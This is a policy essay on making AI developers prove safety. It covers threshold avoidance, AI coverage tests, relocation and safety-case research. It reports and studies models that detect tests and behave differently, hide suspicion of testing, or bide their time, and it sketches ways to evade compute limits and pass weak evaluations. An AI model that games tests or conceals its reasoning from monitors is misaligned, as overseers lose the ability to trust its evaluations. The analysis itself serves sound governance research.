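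The cladding ban was a prescriptive rule, but England has since introduced burden reversal for tall residential buildings. The UK government's *Definition of higher-risk buildings* (2025) explains that a regulator must approve the plans before construction starts and the finished building before anyone moves in. The people who manage the building must also prepare a safety case report. These duties apply to buildings at least 18 metres high or with at least seven storeys.

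The government added the storey count because people it consulted worried that builders would get around a rule based on height alone. The rule measures height to the floor of the top storey, so a seven-storey building with floors 2.9 metres apart would measure only 17.4 metres. Because the rule now also counts storeys, builders can't avoid it just by lowering the ceilings.

If a threshold is lowered, companies can respond by staying below the new one. Some fire safety requirements now start at 11 metres, including sprinklers in new blocks of flats, and Inside Housing reports that property developers are increasingly redesigning projects to stay below that height. A lower threshold also creates much more work. Official minutes from the debate over the cladding ban include an estimate that it would cover more than 100,000 existing buildings at 11 metres, compared with 12,000 at 18 metres.

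The evidence on buildings comes from people who know the industry, but they don't say how many projects shrank. Economists have firmer evidence from France, where extra labour rules apply to companies with 50 or more employees. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed in 2016 that an unusually large number of French companies have just under 50 employees. There are too few frontier AI models for researchers to detect a similar cluster.

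### Presenting a new product as an old one

Approval rules often require less evidence for a product that resembles an approved one. This saves money when the products really are similar, but it gives companies a reason to play down what is new.

The medical device company DePuy sold a metal hip implant in two versions. One capped the patient's own thigh bone, and American regulators never approved it. The other paired a similar metal cup with a conventional stem. It went on sale in the United States in 2005 without a clinical trial, because regulators accepted it as equivalent to older hips. DePuy recalled both versions in 2010 after British data showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years. In 2013, three researchers reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the chain of supposedly equivalent devices behind the American version included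 95 earlier products.

The hip is an example of how an unsafe device can get through a lighter review route, but it isn't evidence that DePuy chose the design to escape review. There is written evidence that Boeing had that motive with the 737 MAX.

The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing wanted regulators to treat the plane as a variant of the existing 737, so that pilots would not need simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if simulator training was required. Congressional investigators found minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification and training work. The employees planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system.

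Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, although a jury acquitted the only employee whom prosecutors charged. The software's design was also at fault, because it relied on a single sensor at a time, but the misleading description made it less likely that anyone outside Boeing would question that design.

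### Avoidance that lowers the danger

Some companies escape a rule by becoming safer. In the United States, industrial sites that hold more than a set amount of certain dangerous chemicals must join a federal risk management programme. The Environmental Protection Agency lets sites leave the programme if they reduce their stocks below the thresholds. In a 2006 survey for the Center for American Progress, Paul Orum identified 284 facilities that had greatly reduced the danger to their neighbours, mostly by switching to safer chemicals or processes. Many were water and sewage works that had stopped using chlorine gas.

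The threshold for chlorine is 2,500 pounds. A site that cuts its stock from 20,000 pounds to a single 2,000-pound cylinder reduces its largest possible leak by 90%. This makes the neighbours safer even if its managers did it only to avoid paperwork. But the site may then need ten times as many deliveries, which moves some of the danger to the roads and the supplier's depot.

Whether staying under a threshold makes people safer depends on how closely the threshold tracks the danger. Chlorine is poisonous, so storing less of it directly reduces the harm a leak can do. A building's height is a looser guide to the danger from fire. According to the UK government, there were 10.8 deaths per 1,000 fires in English flats of ten or more storeys between April 2010 and March 2025, including the deaths at Grenfell, and 4.3 per 1,000 in flats of four to nine storeys. A builder who cuts a project from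 ten storeys to six probably makes it safer, but one who cuts it from seven to six to use combustible cladding may not.

The public inquiry into the Grenfell fire called a definition based only on height "essentially arbitrary in nature" and said the presence of people who would struggle to escape was more relevant. The regulator reviewed the definition and found too little evidence to change it. This problem is harder for AI laws, because most of them estimate a model's danger from the amount of computing used to train it.

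### Coverage tests in AI law

Lawmakers measure training in operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The table shows the main coverage tests, using comparisons from *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, and *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the Future of Privacy Forum. None of these laws or bills requires proof of safety before release, but a law that did would also need a coverage test.

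| Law or bill | Training computing | Money | Other ways to be covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²³ operations for basic duties, 10²⁵ for the full set | None | The EU's AI Office can name a smaller model |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | $500 million in yearly revenue for the heaviest duties | None |
| Great American AI Act (2026 discussion draft) | More than 10²⁶ | $50 million in revenue for any developer, with extra duties for larger ones | Yearly advice on updating the definitions, from 2028 |
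| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | More than 10²⁶, or 10²⁵ for further training of a covered model | $100 million in computing costs, or $10 million for further training | None |
| Michigan's HB 4668 (pending) | None | $5 million in computing for the model and $100 million across the developer's models in a year | None |

The number of models covered depends heavily on the threshold. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ operations (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The European threshold of 10²⁵ therefore covered about six times as many of the listed models as a threshold of 10²⁶. Anthropic's Mythos was not among the three, even though its ability to find software vulnerabilities had alarmed the White House a month earlier. Mythos may still exceed 10²⁶, because the list depends on estimates and developers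 rarely publish the number of operations.

The $500 million test protects small companies from the cost of compliance, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. The start-up Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that earned $400 million last year and earns $4 billion this year does not face the heaviest duties until January. The state laws use the revenue test only to define "large" developers, so smaller ones that exceed the computing limit still have some duties, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains.

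The EU's code of practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Developers that sign it must generally use outside evaluators. According to CSIS, they can skip this step if the model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if they cannot find suitable experts.

A chain of comparisons could weaken this safeguard, as it did with hip implants. If each new model is 10% riskier than the last, every comparison looks reasonable, but the tenth successor is about 2.6 times as risky as the original. The code could prevent this by requiring every comparison to be with a model that outsiders had tested. A developer could also describe a new ability as a small improvement to an old one, much as Boeing did with MCAS.

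### How a powerful model could stay under a computing limit

A common estimate is that training a model takes six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for each token (a piece of text, often part of a word). Running the finished model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. These rough estimates are enough to show several ways around a limit on computing.

One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. The figures below are invented but plausible:

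- Training a large model with 500 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens: 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations
- Using it to write 2 trillion tokens of training text: 2 × 10²⁴
- Training a small model with 50 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, including that text: 6 × 10²⁴

Training the small model and generating its training text take 8 × 10²⁴ operations in total. That is 8% of the American limit and 80% of the EU's limit for full duties. If the large model generated 5 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵, just over the EU limit. The preamble to the EU AI Act includes the operations used to generate training text in the total. Under a law that left them out, only the 6 × 10²⁴ operations used to train the small model would count.

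A distilled model usually loses some of the larger model's abilities, but a small model can still be very capable. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point to OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many larger models of its time in mathematics and coding. They think o1-mini almost certainly fell outside SB 1047. Its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 on those subjects within months.

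Distillation does not help a developer avoid coverage much if it also made the large model, because that model already brings the company under the law. It is more useful to a company that trains on a competitor's output. It would also help under a burden-reversal rule that required proof only for each model above the limit, since the developer could keep the large model in-house and sell the small one.

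If a law counted each round of training separately, a developer could also avoid coverage by further training an older model. Suppose a developer used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model last year and uses another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it. The total, 1.1 × 10²⁶, exceeds the American limit, but neither round does alone. California's law closes this loophole by counting the original training and later improvements together.

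Other counting questions are harder. Training runs often fail partway through and restart from a saved copy. If a run takes 9.7 × 10²⁵ operations and the developer has to repeat 5% of the work, counting the repetition raises the total to about 1.02 × 10²⁶. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask what happens if a covered model discovers a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a model below the limit. They expect states to answer such questions differently, and companies to exploit the uncertainty to stay just below a limit.

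The developer can also use more computing when it runs the model. Many models do better on hard problems when they have longer to reason, though this helps more with some tasks than others. If the 50-billion-parameter model writes a million tokens of reasoning, it uses about 10¹⁷ operations. A thousand copies working on the same problem use 10²⁰. Doing this for a million problems would take about 10²⁶ operations, as much as the American limit allows for training. None of it would count toward the limit, which covers only training.

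### What developers have done so far

No public record shows a frontier developer shrinking a model or changing its training to stay below a legal limit. Small models are cheaper to run, so OpenAI would have had a good commercial reason to make o1-mini even without any law.

This is weak evidence about how developers would respond to burden reversal, because complying with laws like SB 53 hurts developers far less than making a model worse would. A rule that could delay a release for months would give them a much stronger reason to avoid coverage. Outsiders would also find avoidance hard to detect. Boeing's minutes, for example, became public only after two planes had crashed and Congress had investigated.

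Companies can also try to change a law before it passes. Early versions of the RAISE Act and SB 53 required outside evaluations at some stage, but the final versions did not. CSIS reports that the requirement met fierce opposition in New York and that both removals came amid industry opposition. For a large developer, persuading legislators to narrow a law may be much cheaper than redesigning a model to fall outside it.

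Legislators sometimes narrow a definition for reasons other than lobbying. An earlier version of New York's bill had a separate test for distilled models, prompted by concern about low-cost models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CSIS thinks legislators probably dropped it because developers could find other ways to make small models powerful, so a list of known techniques would soon have been out of date.

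### Covering companies or capabilities instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover companies instead of models. Their sample text would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They also mention other possible triggers, such as spending on computing alone. Regulators could then look at everything a covered company does, including its small models, internal use and protection of trade secrets.

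This would make most of the tricks above useless to the largest developers. A company that distilled a model, or ran a thousand copies of a small one, would still be the same company with the same budget. It could escape only by spending less than $1 billion, and it would then probably lose its place at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to financial regulation, where a bank's products change quickly and a failure in one part of the bank can make the others unsafe.

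A requirement to prove safety can cover a whole company, as it does for Britain's train operators. A regulator could require an AI developer to prove that its testing and security are good enough, and then to submit further evidence for its riskiest systems.

But a spending threshold has its own loopholes. A company could split its research between affiliates, give work to contractors or classify some research as customer support. If it spends $1.2 billion on research and moves $300 million of that into another category, it falls below the threshold while doing the same research. A law can add affiliates' spending together, but somebody still has to check the accounts. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition also depends partly on the "express or foreseeable aim" of the research, which would leave much room for legal dispute.

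A spending test also exempts small companies with dangerous models. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models could become as dangerous as those the bill covered, or more so. This gap matters more as the cost of copying a frontier model falls. The EU's power to name individual models is one way to address it. California considered a slower process, which would have required the attorney general to ask the legislature for permission to cover smaller developers, but later abandoned it.

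A rule covering any model that can do something dangerous, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon, would follow the danger more closely than one based on computing or spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that it would discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, since a company that never tests for them would never learn that the rule applies. They add that these abilities may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.

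That objection is strongest when a developer can decide whether to test. A law could instead require testing from companies that spend above a set amount, then base the proof each system needs on the results. It could also treat an untested model as dangerous until the developer shows otherwise. A developer would then gain nothing by refusing to test, though it could still test poorly. Smaller companies would still need some other check, such as the EU's power to designate their models as posing systemic risk.

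### Withheld releases and threats to leave

An AI developer can train a model in one country, run it in a second and sell access in a third, whereas an oil company that dislikes British safety law cannot move its North Sea field to another country.

So far, European rules have most clearly affected where companies release products. Google launched its Bard chatbot in 180 countries in May 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July, after questions from the Irish data protection regulator. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones until 2025, citing competition law.

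These disputes were mainly about privacy and competition, not catastrophic risk, and the companies did not move their research in response. But the disputes show that a developer may give up a market temporarily rather than change a product for it. If the product is unsafe, a rule that keeps it out protects only the people in that market.

Threats to leave are weaker evidence, because a company has a reason to make them while legislators are still writing a law, whether or not it intends to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave.

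Developers are building abroad. In 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced large data centres in Abu Dhabi and Norway. American law did not require proof of safety at the time, and cheap power, local investment and new customers are enough to explain these projects. But the projects make relocation easier later, because a company that already has computers in several countries can respond to a new rule by running a job in a different country, without building anything.

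### Whether strict rules drive industry abroad

The European Commission's *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015) surveyed companies affected by the chemicals law, including 1,076 by telephone and 566 online. Between 80% and 85% said the law had not changed their imports or exports. About two-thirds saw no effect on their international competitiveness. Most manufacturers and importers that did see an effect said it was negative.

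These results are reassuring, but REACH also applies to imports. A company that moved its factory to Turkey would still have to register the chemicals it sold in Europe, so moving would not free it from much of the regulation. The survey therefore suggests that a rule tied to sales does not drive out much industry, but it provides little evidence about a rule that applies only to work done in a particular place. It may also have missed some departures, because companies that had closed or left Europe altogether were less likely to answer.

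Companies that stay may also shift resources from research and development to compliance, as nearly half of the survey's respondents said they had done. In the telephone survey, 26% reported more research activity, but only 10% of online respondents said their research budgets had grown. Some of the compliance work was useful, since companies learned more about their chemicals and withdrew some with undesirable hazards. But many felt that the extra research only met legal requirements and did not lead to better products.

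Studies of American pollution law find more movement. In 2002, the economist Michael Greenstone estimated that counties facing stricter air pollution rules lost about 590,000 jobs over 15 years relative to other counties. A factory in a lightly regulated county could still sell to customers in a strict one, so companies could avoid the rules by moving. Some of the jobs probably moved only a short distance, and the estimate does not show how many the country as a whole lost.

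Rema Hanna found in 2010 that the Clean Air Act led regulated American multinationals to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. These effects are modest, but factories are expensive to move, and pollution rules add to a company's costs without stopping it from operating. A rule that stopped a developer from training its next model would give it a much stronger reason to move abroad.

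William Wardell documented that after the United States tightened its drug rules in 1962, many new medicines reached British patients years before they reached American patients. Companies kept selling in the United States but launched new drugs first in countries that required less proof. AI developers could do the same, and the countries where they launched first would take on more of the early risk. Other countries would at least learn from that experience, unless the harm crossed borders.

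### Limits on movement

A finished model is very easy to move abroad. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer that in about 27 minutes. A rule that covered only models stored in one country would be almost useless unless that country also controlled their export.

Training is much harder to move because it needs so many chips. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes roughly 32,000 chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, which gives it influence over data centres in other countries. OpenAI's project in Abu Dhabi, for example, depended on American export licences. But a licence controls training only if the government attaches safety conditions to it and checks that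 the operator follows them.

SB 1047 would have required cloud companies and other operators of large computing clusters to know who their customers were, according to CSIS. A similar duty in several countries would make it harder for a developer to train a large model under another company's name, but it would do little about small distilled models, which need far fewer chips.

A developer that moved to avoid a rule could also lose staff. Many leading researchers live around San Francisco, and California law makes most non-compete agreements unenforceable, so employees who wanted to stay could join a rival nearby. This is probably a bigger obstacle to moving a whole company than to opening a foreign office, and engineers can run a distant data centre without moving.

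Governments can also restrict who uses a model. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export-control powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. According to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, this in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock calls the result a de facto licensing regime, and criticises the government for improvising with powers not designed for frontier AI and for giving the company no due process.

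The order shows that a government can act quickly against a developer within its reach, but it could also encourage developers to keep some operations elsewhere. A clear requirement to prove safety might drive away less work than sudden bans, even if it demanded more safety spending, because companies can plan for a demanding rule with a known standard and a right of appeal but not for a sudden ban. A US state would have more trouble keeping developers within its reach. Bullock doubts that New York could regulate Californian companies as rigorously as the federal government could.

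Rules tied to market access are the most promising response to relocation, because a developer cannot move its customers. The EU AI Act already applies to companies outside Europe that put their models on the European market. But such rules lead a developer to invest in safety only if access to the market is worth enough. In the worked example, the developer facing the better reviewer pays for the safety programme only if approval is worth more than 625. If its worldwide income is 1,000, a single region's rules can make the programme worthwhile only if that region accounts for more than 62.5% of the income. If presentation work could not fool the reviewer, about 31% would be enough.

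Few regions are likely to reach 62.5% alone, so several would have to adopt similar rules or accept one another's decisions. The effect could then spread beyond those regions, because once a developer has paid for a safer design, it may be cheaper to use it everywhere, as some oil companies did with British safety practices.

Control over market access gives a regulator much less influence over models that never reach the market. A developer could train a model abroad and use it only for its own research or for trading on financial markets. The model could still escape its developer's control or be stolen. The draft Great American AI Act would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use, but a country that regulated only sales would have no reason to require such reports.

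A regulator could deal with this by making approval depend on the developer's conduct everywhere. The FDA inspects foreign factories that make drugs for American patients. Similarly, an AI regulator could refuse to approve any model from a company that would not let inspectors into its overseas data centres. This would give the company a reason to keep its internal work safe too, if it wanted to sell in the regulator's country. It would not influence a foreign military laboratory, or a company that expected to earn more by using its best model only internally.

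## Expert opinion on what research the requirement would fund

A developer that can't avoid the rule or move away has to write a safety case, and the argument it chooses determines which research is worth funding. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) say a developer can argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would behave well even if it had the chance to cause one. For much more powerful systems, they add that a developer could rely on the word of AI advisers that have proved trustworthy.

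"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" rates sixteen examples of arguments that an AI system is safe. It rates them on how soon a developer could use them, how much confidence they could give, and how capable a system they could cover. No example gets full marks on all three. The ratings are the judgement of four researchers in March 2024, but they suggest that a strict reviewer would create demand for new research.

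### Arguing that the system is unable to cause harm

Testers first list ways the system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they set "proxy tasks" that are safe to run and that any system able to cause the catastrophe that way should be able to do. They then train the system on human demonstrations of those tasks, because a model can have abilities that ordinary questions do not reveal. If the system still fails, it probably lacks the ability.

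Clymer and colleagues say researchers do not yet understand when this training reliably brings out hidden abilities. A safety case would reward work on that problem, and on forecasting how much a model might improve after release. It could also reward unlearning, in which the developer removes dangerous knowledge from a model and keeps checking that it has not come back.

The easiest way to meet the requirement is to test weakly. If a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, a developer that tries ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no success. With 150 tries, the chance falls to 5%. A developer can also test the model on a proxy task that is harder than the real one, so that failing the proxy doesn't show that the model would fail the real task. Requiring a wide margin between what the system can do and what would be dangerous makes both methods less useful. *Intolerable Risk Threshold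 Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends such margins.

This argument gets weaker as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expect that a system able to do half of the paid mental work in a large economy would have some of the dangerous abilities. Research that only supports claims that a model lacks these abilities would therefore lose much of its value at the frontier.

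### Arguing that safeguards would stop it

In this type of safety argument, the developer concedes that the system could do harm and has to show that nobody can get past the protections around it. A red team tests those protections by acting as a determined attacker. The developer must also keep the model's weights secure, since a thief could run the model without any safeguards. A developer who relies on this argument has reason to spend on monitoring, computer security and better red teams.

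Developers can already measure some of the evidence on misuse by customers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's model Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-positive rate.

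Those figures would not be enough for a safety case, because they do not show how much harmful use both methods miss. The false alarms are also a problem, because if 1,000 out of 10 million conversations are harmful, a system with these rates catches 780 of them and flags about 100,000 harmless ones. Finding a way to separate the harmful conversations from the harmless ones among those flagged would be an investment in safety.

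The red team has to be at least as good as the attackers it imitates. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could match the combined participants in its public reward programme at finding ways around its safeguards on biological and chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal in October, nearly three months early. This is an encouraging sign that such research can succeed quickly, though Anthropic set the test and judged the result.

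A developer that wanted safety testing to find no problems could hire a mediocre red team and give it little time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, says in *Safety cases at AISI* that before anyone trusts a search that found no problems, the developer needs to show that the searchers were capable and had good reasons to succeed.

Developers can use the same argument for a system that might work against them, with the red team playing the part of the system. The argument is harder to make in this case because the developer has to show that people can think of plans as good as the system's own. Clymer and colleagues doubt this will be possible for systems whose work people cannot reliably check.

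### Arguing that the system can be trusted

This argument requires evidence that the system behaves well across a wide range of tests and will continue to do so after release. Rare failures are one obstacle. If a model goes badly wrong once in a million conversations, a test of 100,000 conversations has a 90% chance of missing the problem, but a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would have about 100 such failures daily.

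Clymer and colleagues suggest arranging several AI systems so that one failure is not enough to cause a disaster. Suppose three systems would all have to fail at once, and each fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a billion. But if 1% of failures have a shared cause that affects all three, they fail together about one time in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as often. Developers who have to make a safety case would therefore benefit from finding out why models fail together and how to build models that fail independently.

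Another obstacle is that a system may behave well only because it is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues think ruling this out for advanced systems will probably take fundamental research. Candidates include interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings, and research on how behaviour learned in one setting carries over to another.

Good test results can mislead even without any such plan. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (James Henry, 2026) recounts Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it but said in more than 80% of them that it suspected a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals they associated with this suspicion, misbehaviour rose to as much as 8–9%, though it stayed between 0% and 5% in most settings. Even the highest rate was below the previous model's, which was about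 11%. Anthropic interpreted the results to mean that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles.

### From a claim to a research budget

Suppose a reviewer asks a developer to support the claim that the model misbehaves less than 1% of the time when tempted, whether or not it suspects a test. The Sonnet results are far too weak for that. Zero failures in 100 scenarios would support only a rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence. If the model suspected a test in 80 of those scenarios, only the other 20 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and they support only a rate below 14%.

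To get below 1%, the developer needs about 300 clean results in which the model did not suspect a test. If it continues to see through 80% of scenarios, the developer has to write 1,500. It also needs to detect suspicion that the model doesn't mention. With invented but plausible prices, the budget might look like this:

| What the developer has to show | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model behaves well when it suspects nothing | 1,500 realistic scenarios at £400 each | £600,000 |
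| The developer can detect unspoken suspicion | Six researchers for a year, at £500,000 each including computing | £3,000,000 |
| The results hold up | An outside team repeats the tests | £400,000 |
| **Total** | | **£4,000,000** |

The cheap alternative is to train the model to stop mentioning its suspicions, for perhaps £50,000, and then run 300 ordinary scenarios for £120,000. The result would look the same to a reviewer who sees only the model's outputs, so the developer would have little reason to spend the other £3.8 million.

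If approval is worth £1 billion, the full programme justifies its extra cost if it raises the chance of approval by at least 0.4 percentage points. The cost is therefore a minor obstacle for a large developer. The more important questions are whether the reviewer asks for evidence from inside the model and whether six researchers can produce it in a year.

Stricter claims shift spending away from testing. Supporting a rate below 1 in 100,000 in the same way would take 1.5 million scenarios and cost £600 million. Long before testing became that expensive, a developer would do better to pay for research that explains why the model behaves well.

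### Why AISI funds safety-case research

UK AISI does not expect anyone to write a full safety case soon for systems much more advanced than today's. It gives this as a reason to begin with sketches, which set out the argument a developer might make and guess at the missing evidence. The gaps in evidence show which research to do first. Researchers also disagree widely, including about whether capable models would try to get around safety measures. A detailed sketch gives them something specific to criticise.

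AISI's alignment team uses the sketches to divide large problems into smaller ones that specialists in existing fields could solve. In the team's research agenda, UK AISI writes, "No known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that roughly matches people across most mental work.

The Alignment Project is a fund of more than £27 million backed by UK AISI, other governments, charities, and companies including OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. According to UK AISI, its grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, so the largest would have covered only a third of the research on unspoken suspicion in the example.

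This is some evidence that safety cases can direct research towards useful questions. It also shows that they can do so without burden reversal, since no law made anyone contribute. The extra effect of a legal requirement would have to come from the amount spent, because a developer that needs approval could spend more on a single system than the fund's total.

### A critique from safety engineers

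In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York say they think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out most of the method. They object that AI safety cases mainly justify a finished system. The developer trains a model, looks for dangerous behaviour and, if it finds none, argues that the model is safe. In other industries, the argument starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of use. The York researchers point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

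They warn that a safety argument made late can become "paper safety", a formality for approving a decision the developer has already made. Kelly described a similar "apologetic" safety case, in which engineers explain away faults they find too late.

Feakins and colleagues propose that developers first try to remove each hazard, then reduce whatever risk they cannot remove, and finally record who accepted the remaining risk and why. For biological weapons, developers would start by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Because there is too much data to catch everything, they would also train the model to refuse harmful requests and add further protections, and they would have to account for each step.

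A reviewer who followed this approach would instead reward developers for spending on the choice of data and training methods, and perhaps for giving up some performance to keep a model's written reasoning readable. Tests on the finished model would still matter, but a good score could not make up for careless design. The approach would also require more records, and experience in the nuclear industry shows that these can grow without much benefit.

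The critique barely addresses how to prove that an advanced system is safe. Its worked example arranges existing techniques into a diagram and does not test whether developers who use the method build safer models. Feakins and colleagues suggest that ALARP can help when even a tiny chance of human extinction makes the possible harm seem infinite. But if the harm really is infinite, no precaution costs grossly more than it is worth, so a developer following ALARP could never stop adding precautions.

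Feakins and colleagues also disagree with Clymer and colleagues about "risk cases". Clymer and colleagues want independent experts to write the case against each system, so that the reviewer hears both sides. Feakins and colleagues reply that the British defence ministry considered and rejected risk cases, which Haddon-Cave had meant to replace safety cases. That history is weak evidence against the newer proposal, which adds an opponent instead of renaming a document. If the regulator paid for risk cases, requiring proof of safety would also fund research by people with no interest in approval.

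### What researchers said when asked

One writer on AI safety emailed researchers who were working on safety cases for AI and asked whether the method would help. Clymer and one anonymous expert replied. The writer did not report how many people received the questions, and supplemented the answers with quotations from earlier papers and posts. The two experts' reasons are useful, but two people who had chosen to work on safety cases are not a representative sample of expert opinion.

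The anonymous expert expected safety cases to have a strong, positive influence. The expert argued that developers want to release systems that may be unsafe and so should have to explain why a release is safe enough.

Clymer was more guarded, and expected most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. Working on safety cases had changed what Clymer thought was worth studying. It led Clymer to worry about failures too rare to appear in tests, and to conclude that developers should combine varied models that do not share the same faults. But Clymer also thought that publishing full safety cases was more work than it was worth, and that ordinary alignment research inside a company would do more good. For the near future, Clymer preferred reports in which companies describe the risks they have found.

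The sharpest criticism came from earlier writing by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. Like Leveson, Greenblatt fears that writing a safety case puts researchers in the mindset of arguing *for* safety. Feakins and colleagues accept that AI safety cases carry this danger, but think that collecting evidence about risk throughout development would avoid it.

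Greenblatt also worries about researchers building tests whose results would change nothing even if they revealed danger. This is a strong objection to voluntary safety cases but a much weaker one to requiring proof of safety, since a bad result could then stop a release. The objection is therefore partly an argument for giving the reviewer the power to block releases.

### If nobody can make the case yet

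For the most capable systems, requiring proof of safety may amount to a halt. Greenblatt estimated that if systems that outperform top human experts arrived within about four years, the chance that companies would make a high-assurance safety case before deploying them was below 20%. The estimate is low partly because a company would have to protect the model from the most capable governments and rule out that the model was hiding its aims. Greenblatt also thought companies were unlikely to pause without outside pressure.

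Clymer, answering by email, thought companies could already give high assurance against chemical and biological misuse, because skilled testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's safeguards and had found it hard to get around them. Clymer expected it to take at least five years before companies could give high assurance against extinction-level threats from vastly superhuman AI. So a rule that judged each danger separately would halt some systems and not others.

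Clymer did think that developers could become more than 90% confident that a superintelligent system was safe, and perhaps 95% confident after a couple of years of careful research. The argument would start with a system that people have good reason to trust with limited tasks. That system would help build and check a slightly more capable one, which would do the same for the next. The weakness is that the risk of a mistake grows with each handover. If each has a 99% chance of being sound, the chance that ten in a row are all sound is only about 90%. A remaining 10% risk of extinction is far above any of the ceilings that Wasil and colleagues suggest.

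Supporters of burden reversal expect that a halt would lead developers to fund alignment research. Raman and colleagues also recommend requiring developers to show safety as a way to encourage compliance. Sceptics expect developers to spend the money on lobbying and moving abroad. Economic models predict that developers will do no research if they think they can never meet the standard. Supporters and sceptics disagree about whether developers could ever meet it.

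A company can pay for both research and lobbying, so the dispute is about how long it expects the rule to last. Suppose a halt costs a developer £500 million a month, and a research programme has a 10% chance of ending it a year early. The programme is worth £600 million if the rule is certain to stay, but only £120 million if there is an 80% chance that the legislature will repeal the rule first. Lobbying that makes repeal more likely therefore reduces spending on research, even if the two budgets never compete directly.

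Long research projects are also less attractive to companies because they delay approval. Companies do invest in slow, risky projects, but they may prefer to sell older models in the meantime and let someone else pay for the research.

### What interpretability can deliver soon

The recent history of interpretability gives some idea of which research might succeed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once wrote that recent breakthroughs had given the field "a real chance of success" if it moved fast enough to keep up with AI. He hoped for a much fuller understanding of how models work.

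Anthropic's interpretability team had long tried to break models down into parts and explain completely how those parts produce behaviour. On 3 December 2026 the team said it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete explanation had proved difficult, and recent misbehaviour by AI systems had created an urgent need to find out what the models had been "thinking". Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

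One of the more useful results so far is a method for turning a model's internal activity into readable text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one AI model to describe the activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. A close reconstruction means the description captured much of the information in the activity. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

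The £3 million in the example was meant to buy this kind of evidence, and Anthropic produced it without a law requiring proof of safety. It is a clear advance since 2024, when Wasil and colleagues conceded that such research could not yet meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. But the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions. According to Lindsey, tools that translate internal activity into text are now the basis for monitors that Anthropic runs on its products, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

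The need for these tools is also growing. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Evidence from written reasoning could therefore get weaker while a developer is still preparing its safety case.

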